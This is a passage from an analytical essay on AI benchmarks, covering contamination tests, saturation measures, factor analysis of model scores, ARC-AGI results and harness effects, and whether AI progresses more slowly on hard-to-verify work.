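The most direct way to check a benchmark is to build a new version using the original method and see whether models score as well on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and investigated why the models' scores fell on the new test while their ranking held.

They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the website that ImageNet's makers had used, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. The drop could have come from chance, from years of tuning systems to the old test, or from the new photographs being harder. Chance would shift a score by only about 1 point with that many photographs. Tuning should have inflated the newest systems' scores the most, because their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old test. But the newest systems tended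 to lose the least. In percentages, the scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a system that scores 60% on the old test scores about 46% on the new one, and a system that scores 80% scores about 69%, so a 20-point lead grows to 22 points. That left harder photographs as the most likely cause of the drop, and scores almost returned to their old level when Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of the new candidates. The progress on ImageNet was therefore real. But if small differences in how people pick photographs can lower a system's score by 11 points, a claim that it has reached "human-level" accuracy means little.

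Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran a similar experiment on LLMs. GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, had been public since 2021. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any LLM, and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

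Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, and the models most likely to reproduce the old questions tended to drop the most. The leading models' scores barely fell. Even the models that had overfitted could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small one, dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that cleaner training data explains the leading models' results. Only the largest of Mistral's models showed no drop, and the company is unlikely to have taken special care with the data for that one alone.

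Newer experiments are less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests two Chinese models on 89 programming tasks before and after small changes to the requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, although both models still solved most of the tasks and Kimi stayed ahead. But the modified tasks may be harder as well as less familiar. Zhang and colleagues had ruled this out for GSM1k by timing people on both sets of problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) has the same weakness. It reports that six models lost an average of 7 points when researchers reworded 100 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to refer to things indirectly.

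*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* has more direct evidence of contamination in base models, which are LLMs trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one case it reproduced a typo. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek's base model recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8k.

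The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The penalty is harsh because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them, so the new ranking isn't necessarily right either.

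The result does support Hardt's doubts about rankings of LLMs, because ERNIE had seen far more of the tests than its rivals.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and classified 29 as highly saturated. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best, and divided it by the gap's standard error to get R. They then calculated a saturation index:

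S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and they treat an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

The count of 29, "nearly half" of the benchmarks, is rough because it depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. The usual standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. They replaced that number with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 90%. Their method treats the benchmark as having 100 questions and gives an S of about 0.78, which is high saturation. With the usual formula, the same gap is about five standard errors wide and S is practically zero. The usual formula ranks the benchmarks by saturation in much the same order, but it keeps only 18% of them in the same category,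 out of the paper's five.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference to saturation, though this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. If the result holds up, models can saturate tests they have not memorised, either because developers have tuned them to that kind of question or because the models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturating a valid benchmark can be a sign of real progress.

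Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of reasoning across many disciplines built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, shows how fast scores can rise. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable used tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even if the later score were inflated by 16 points, as much as Kimi lost on the modified programming tasks, the rise would still be about 50 points in less than two years.

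That rise is too large to dismiss, but it is on only one exam. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that the old method of making a hard benchmark is obsolete. That method was to write short, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts answer better than AI does. Tests that drop one of those restrictions, for instance by using images or much longer tasks, are far from saturated.

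### Why scores rise together

If models were only learning to pass particular tests, we would have little reason to expect a model that is good at mathematics to be good at law too. Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They developed factor analysis to find how few underlying quantities could explain this pattern.

The method is easiest to see with invented scores for four models on three tests:

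| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The mean score on every test is 50. To measure how much the twelve scores vary, we subtract 50 from each, square the results and add them up, which gives 6,800. If we use each model's average as our guess for all three of its scores, the same calculation on the guesses gives 6,000. The model's average, which is the general factor here, therefore accounts for 6,000 / 6,800, or 88%, of the variation.

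B and C do better at coding and worse at mathematics than their averages predict, while A and D do the opposite. A second factor, for relative strength in coding versus mathematics, would account for all of the remaining 12%.

Real tests differ in how strongly they depend on the general factor, so the usual model is

score of model i on test j = mⱼ + λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here mⱼ is the mean score on the test, gᵢ is the model's general factor, λⱼ is how much the test depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is what is left over. In the invented table every λ is 1, so a simple average works.

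Researchers have found such factors in language models, but they disagree about the number. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text), while Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, reviews these studies and notes that the results depend on which models are analysed, and that researchers have to work out afterwards what each factor represents.

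The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on the largest collection of scores, places models on a single scale of general capability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that shows the expected score for a model at each level of the index. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models released years apart, even if no single benchmark is both easy enough for the old one and hard enough for the new one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this one number predicts scores on 39 benchmarks well.

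Epoch AI used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to see what else the scores contained. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks contributed to it in the same direction. The second was barely larger than expected from random data. Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were from OpenAI.

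Half of the variation is a lot for one number to explain, though far less than in the invented table. The figure may be slightly too high because many models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the scores of similar models. Such estimates tend to fit the overall pattern better than real results would.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares pairs of benchmarks using a correlation that is 1 when both rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

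Epoch AI points out that the time span inflates these figures, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. Suppose A in the invented table is the oldest model and D the newest. Over the whole period, models with higher averages do as well or better on every test. But of the two most recent models, D is 40 points ahead of C in mathematics and no better at coding. So there can be a strong general factor across years even when the models available today differ greatly.

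### What the general factor could be

In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers raise them all at once because customers want all of them.

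Computing power could be a common cause of higher scores on benchmarks and other tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Ruan and colleagues (2024), who estimated models' hidden capabilities from their benchmark scores and related them to the computing power used in training. Within a family of models, each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a fixed amount of capability. This helps explain why the scores rise together, but it doesn't show whether the extra computing power improves one general ability or many separate ones.

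Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. This is some evidence that progress in one field does not automatically carry over to others. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries stronger evidence, since such material would be less necessary if progress did carry over. Neither point is decisive, because a company might buy specialised data even if general training already produced most of the improvement.

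A better test is to give models tasks they are unlikely to have practised. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers probably did not train them on. When models have to rebuild a whole program from its documentation, they also do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These results are hard to explain if models learn only the tasks that developers prepare them for. The results are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks that are also hard to check. Epoch AI still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

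Skills probably carry over to similar tasks, while developers pay to cover more distant ones. Progress would be broad either way, which counts against the claim that models are only getting better at a few narrow tests. But if that breadth depends mostly on developers' spending, broad progress would continue only as long as they kept paying for it, and it would lag wherever nobody had bought training data. Factor analysis can't reveal such gaps because it only covers abilities that someone has already found a way to score.

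### Why benchmarks missed economic effects

If the general factor reflects broad ability, one might expect it to affect the economy quickly. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models were getting half of them right.

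Burnham replied that people expect more of benchmarks than they should. His example was GDPval, OpenAI's test of digital tasks from a wide range of occupations. The model gets clear instructions and all the documents it needs, and usually returns a single document. Few jobs consist of tasks this self-contained, and Burnham thinks the catchy name encouraged people to read too much into the results. He compared GDPval's tasks to fixing bugs. AI that can fix bugs has changed how programmers spend their time without replacing them, and he expects good results on GDPval to mean something similar for other office workers. When he spoke, models had nearly saturated GDPval but were doing badly on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

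Part of the explanation is that few researchers working on language models a decade ago saw them as candidates for paid work, so researchers wrote cheap, simple tests and did not try to predict economic effects. By the time models were good enough for those effects to matter, many of the tests were nearly obsolete. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a set of current agent benchmarks together covers 85.4% of the skills people use at work but still only 56.5% of the activities they carry out.

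Models can do worse at real work than on benchmarks and still improve at the same rate on both. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models lose some ability when they move from benchmarks to real work, and that this "messiness tax" may be a constant fraction. Suppose the length of the longest task a model can handle on a benchmark doubles every six months, and in real work it can handle only tasks a quarter as long. Closing that gap takes two doublings, so real-world ability trails the benchmark by a year but grows at the same rate. If the tax rises as tasks get longer, real-world ability grows more slowly than the scores. Finding out which is true would take repeated measurements of models doing real work, and when the essay appeared in November 2025, such field experiments were few and their results mixed.

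## What happened to the tests built to measure general intelligence?

Chollet designed ARC to be easy for people, hard for machines and impossible to pass from memory. If AI were advancing only on narrow benchmarks, scores on ARC should have stayed low, and for about five years they did. Then AI systems began to score well on one version after another. The third and hardest version came out in March 2026, and by September a model had scored 99.9% on it.

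### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and then draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every square right. In a typical puzzle, green lines run across a black background, and any black area they completely enclose turns yellow in the "after" grid. Most people see this rule quickly. A programmer could easily write code for it, but other puzzles follow other rules, and the organisers hide the puzzles they use for scoring.

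The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize. Within ten days, ARC Prize reported a record of 39%. That December OpenAI's o3, an early example of an LLM trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used far more computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format and harder rules. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes a study in which between two and ten people with no training attempted each puzzle. At least one person solved each puzzle, but this does not mean that a typical person could solve the whole set. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, and that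 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, so they trail the big companies' models. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder already described the first two versions as effectively saturated, largely because of better harnesses. The jump from 24% to 91.25% therefore measures how fast small teams caught up. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one entry that compresses an open LLM with 176 billion parameters to fit on four graphics cards. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many small engineering choices rather than a single idea.

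### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based video games. At each step the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. One game, labelled tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover this by trying things.

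The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time, and for each level it took the median number of actions among those who finished. If that median is 40, a player who finishes in 40 actions or fewer gets full credit for the level. One who takes 80 gets partial credit, and one who never finishes gets none. The foundation then combines the credit across levels and games into a percentage.

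Counting actions is a reasonable way to measure learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, because each action adds some experience with the game. But the count leaves out prior knowledge, and LLMs have a great deal of it.

A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person gets, because some people finish levels more slowly than the median and those who give up on a level score nothing for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

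At first the models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
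| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### How much may the model remember?

The two columns differ in what information about earlier play the harness sends the model. An LLM doesn't retain anything between actions on its own, so the harness has to send it a record of the game each time, and the harness's developer chooses what to include.

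GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each action, and in July OpenAI complained that the foundation's harness discarded that reasoning after each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them off, which it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

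This casts doubt on some earlier diagnoses. The foundation had studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the attempts showed consistent faults in the models' reasoning. When OpenAI examined Sol's attempts, it too saw a model that "didn't appear too bright", but it traced much of the confusion to the harness, so some of what looked like bad reasoning may have been forgetting.

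Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, if testers report the settings and the cost.

Zeng and colleagues show why Chollet drew the line there. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write the game's rules as a working program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The comparison slightly favors Schema, because it replayed any game that scored below 80 with Sol at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the same model scored about 13%, 38% or 95% on the same games, depending on the software around it. His rule would probably exclude Schema, since its designers supplied the method for working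 out a game and deserve part of the credit.

The foundation now publishes two results for each model where it can. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose what to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none", and finished games more than three times as fast at a lower total cost. Astra could evidently work out the games, and it scored lower under the Standard harness mostly because it lost track of its own work.

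The right score depends on the comparison. The human testers remembered their earlier moves, so the adapter more closely matches the conditions they played under. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes, and no model has yet met that standard.

### How Astra solved the games

Astra's notes resembled algebra. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the time, its position, its lack of cargo and its direction. Elsewhere it wrote a sequence of moves in a shorthand it had made up for that game. Other models had done something similar, but the foundation found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

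The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In the maze game, Astra started with a program to navigate. It added a second when it encountered combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what appeared on the screen. People had no such tools when they played, so the foundation treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

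With the adapter and at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

These systems are efficient only in the number of actions they take. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, which would have covered more than a thousand attempts by people at the rates the foundation paid its testers.

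### Were the tests narrower than their name?

Some very small systems have shown that high scores on at least the early versions of ARC-AGI don't require general intelligence, despite the test's name. ARC Prize gave its top 2025 paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters that scores around 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The network is far too small to hold a conversation, but its score beats the record of June 2024. Another prize-winning system scored between 20% and 34% without any prior training.

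ARC-AGI-2 was harder to beat this way, and the Tiny Recursive Model scored only about 8% on it. But in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the test's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, has since reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the winning score in 2025.

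Large models may have had a different advantage, familiarity with ARC puzzles. The tests present each grid to an LLM as rows of digits. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation's analysis of the 2025 results, noted that a model used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which digit stood for which colour. It had presumably seen many ARC puzzles in training, which would help even with the hidden ones.

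In July a commenter on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge in effect accused developers of training models on large collections of similar games to raise their ARC-AGI-3 scores, and concluded that even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant". The accusation is hard to check because outsiders can't see Astra's training data. If it is true, Astra's low action counts are less impressive, because the model had experience with similar games before its first move.

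The evidence for narrowness is even weaker for the third version, ARC-AGI-3. The high scores in the table all come from general-purpose LLMs. So does Frieder's 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which an open model achieved on a single graphics card. Frieder did not train the model on the test games. The model tried short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. A specialised system that scored as high but could do nothing else would be much better evidence that the games don't require general ability.

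The foundation concedes a different limit. Unlike most of life, every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Did general ability arrive quickly?

The models probably improved more gradually than the jump from under 1% to 99.9% in six months suggests. Schema's 95% shows that in July Sol could already do much of what the public games required, although its official score on the hidden games was 7.8%. That low score was also a poor guide to Sol's other abilities. OpenAI says that by then Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that was otherwise so good, and several sceptical forecasts also relied on low ARC scores.

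The harness doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. Under the foundation's own minimal set-ups, the best score still rose quickly, from 0.51% in March to 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December.

The time each version lasted, about five years for the first, a year for the second and six months for the third, may exaggerate how much progress has sped up. Hardly any money was offered for beating ARC-AGI-1 until the prize began in June 2024, and o3 beat it six months later, no longer than the third version lasted. The third was harder, so this still suggests that AI is improving quickly, but the slow progress in the five years before the prize may have been due as much to a lack of interest as to a lack of ability. The prize seems to have drawn effort to the problem, as earlier contests had.

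The low starting scores aren't evidence of slow progress either. ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so its designers look for tasks that people can do but current models can't. Any test designed this way will start with low scores, however fast models are improving.

### Moving the goalposts

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People who suspect this happened with the ARC tests point out that each test was meant to expose what machines lacked, and that a new one appeared when machines passed.

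The foundation has a good answer to the charge of changing its criteria afterwards, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails even one test that people find easy does not meet that definition, and one that passes may still lack other skills.

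That asymmetry has a limit. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a model has general ability, and that it is equally likely to pass or fail a test. If failing would lower your estimate to 10%, passing must raise it to 50%, because the two estimates have to average 30%. The rise can be small only if you already expected the model to pass. Anyone who treated a score of 7.8% in July as strong evidence against general ability should have raised their estimate substantially in September, unless they had already predicted a score like 99.9%.

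Sometimes it is right to downgrade a test after a machine passes it. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that world-class chess might require something like general intelligence. Deep Blue reached that level with a narrow method, which gave people a good reason to change their minds. The Tiny Recursive Model gives a similar reason to downgrade ARC-AGI-1. Dismissing ARC-AGI-3 because Astra passed it would be moving the goalposts, unless someone shows that a narrow method can pass it too or that Astra had practised on something very similar.

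### What the foundation says remains

The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but not AGI. No model has yet reached 100% under the Standard harness, and nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, where the best contest entry scored 72.56%.

The foundation is now more concerned with invention. Faisal reports that it thinks the year's AI proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. In the foundation's view, leading models can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it formally. ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known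 ones. The foundation will have to find a way to score new ideas without the right answer of a puzzle or the final level of a game.

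## Is AI improving more slowly on work that is hard to check?

Now that AI systems have beaten many of the tests meant to expose their limits, critics often argue more specifically that AI advances quickly where its results are easy to check and lags elsewhere. A task is verifiable if people or software can check its result quickly and reliably, as with a proof or a program with tests. Open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or advising a client, has no such check.

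*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), thinks people who argue this way confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

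### Why an automatic check helps

After an LLM has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and two pass the tests. Each program that passes gets a reward of 1 and each one that fails gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives +0.75 for the programs that passed and −0.25 for the rest. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to favor programs like the two that passed. Running the tests takes seconds, so a developer can repeat this millions of times. In mathematics, the reward can come from a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language.

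Nobody has an automatic test for whether legal advice is wise. Developers can pay experts to grade a model's answers, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) says that current training depends heavily on plentiful data and reliable feedback, and that models are therefore usually worse at tasks where nobody can check the answers by experiment or mathematics.

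An unreliable grader is still useful for training. Suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e. A good answer earns 1 − e on average and a bad one earns e, a difference of 1 − 2e. If the grader is wrong 30% of the time, the difference is 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but it needs about six times as many graded answers (1/0.4²) to separate good from bad equally clearly. This fits Todd's view that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual methods work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer.

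The calculation assumes that the errors are random. If graders consistently prefer long, confident answers, more grading only trains the model to write them.

Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens sorting tasks into "easy" and "hard" to check to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the essay expects AI to take over hard-to-check tasks much sooner when the only obstacle is the expense of checking. A legal brief might belong in that group, since a second lawyer can review it for a fee. A ten-year business strategy does not, because spending more money can't quickly show whether it works.

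### Behind or slower?

Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale, and that ability on verifiable tasks doubles every six months. Suppose also that open-ended ability is now two years behind. Two years is four doublings, so the gap is sixteenfold (2⁴). The table shows what happens next if open-ended ability grows equally fast, and if it grows half as fast.

| Years from now | Verifiable | Open-ended, doubling every 6 months | Open-ended, doubling every 12 months |
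|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 64 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 4 |

If both abilities improve at the same speed, verifiable ability stays sixteen times as high as open-ended ability and two years ahead of it. The difference in points still grows from 15 to 240 over two years, so subtracting one score from the other makes the gap appear to widen. If open-ended ability improves at the slower speed, the gap reaches 64-fold after two years and the delay lengthens too. Open-ended ability would not reach 256 until year eight, six years after verifiable ability did.

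Kapoor and colleagues therefore need measurements from at least two dates to show that the chasm is growing in the sense that matters for the claim about pace. The main result they cite comes from one round of tests, in a project called CRUX. They had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not do the work, but the reviewers might have found papers by the previous year's agents far worse. Kapoor and colleagues will repeat the tests with newer models. In a separate note, Narayanan allows that the weaknesses in creativity and judgement seen in CRUX could soon disappear.

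Todd, who has more data on trends, concedes that a few abilities may be improving more slowly than average: research taste (the ability to pick good problems and experiments), conceptual reasoning and creative writing. Slower progress in research taste alone could matter a great deal. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modelled when AI will outperform top experts. Assuming that one hard-to-supervise part of research taste improves at a sixth of the speed delayed the date from June 2027 to February 2029.

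### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of fast progress on work that is easy to check. In mid-2025, models were reported to have matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open research problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

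OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems on a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. One 199-page paper proves a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. About six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis.

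These results fit the critics' account less well than they first seem to, because only 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof in Lean, which software can check. The model wrote the rest in ordinary mathematical prose, which experts have to read line by line, so mathematics as people practise it is often hard to check. The model also wasn't limited to results that are easy to confirm. A counterexample, a single case that refutes a general statement, is often easy to check once found, but Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of the results as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

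Some of the proofs also impressed mathematicians in ways that Lean can't score. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favorite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He found that OpenAI's model had used it in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The idea was already in print, but he was impressed to see it work in such different places. Similarly, the paper on the weakened Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

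We can learn much less from these results about whether the model can think of questions worth asking, because nobody scored that. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had already stated, and it solved or made progress on 9% of them.

### Freelance projects and legal work

The best-known measure of how well AI does ordinary paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects where the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

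Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, give one way to compare this rise with progress on an easily graded test. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose 27-fold in 13 months, from 0.026 to 0.70. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months, a 33-fold rise in the odds. By this measure, the freelance score rose faster. The comparison is rough, since it covers one benchmark of each kind and the later exam score came from a model with tools, but the result is the opposite of what the pace claim predicts.

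Scores that count only complete successes can make progress look sudden. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models released over three years tried to reproduce the same piece of research. Finer grading showed steady improvement in an ability that had seemed to appear all at once. The earliest attempts were so bad that a checker would have had nothing to grade, which made the task look impossible to check. A score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index may likewise have hidden many near misses. If so, agents in 2025 were better than they looked and have improved less abruptly since.

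Todd's example from law has the same pattern. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. This counts against the idea that progress has stalled on work that takes professional judgement. But we can't calculate a growth rate to compare with mathematics, because the starting score was zero.

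Some of his other evidence is about popularity. He reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and these books bring in about 10% of revenue. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. Readers' preferences are relevant to creative writing, but liking a passage is a poor test of whether a model can write a good novel.

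### Philosophical arguments

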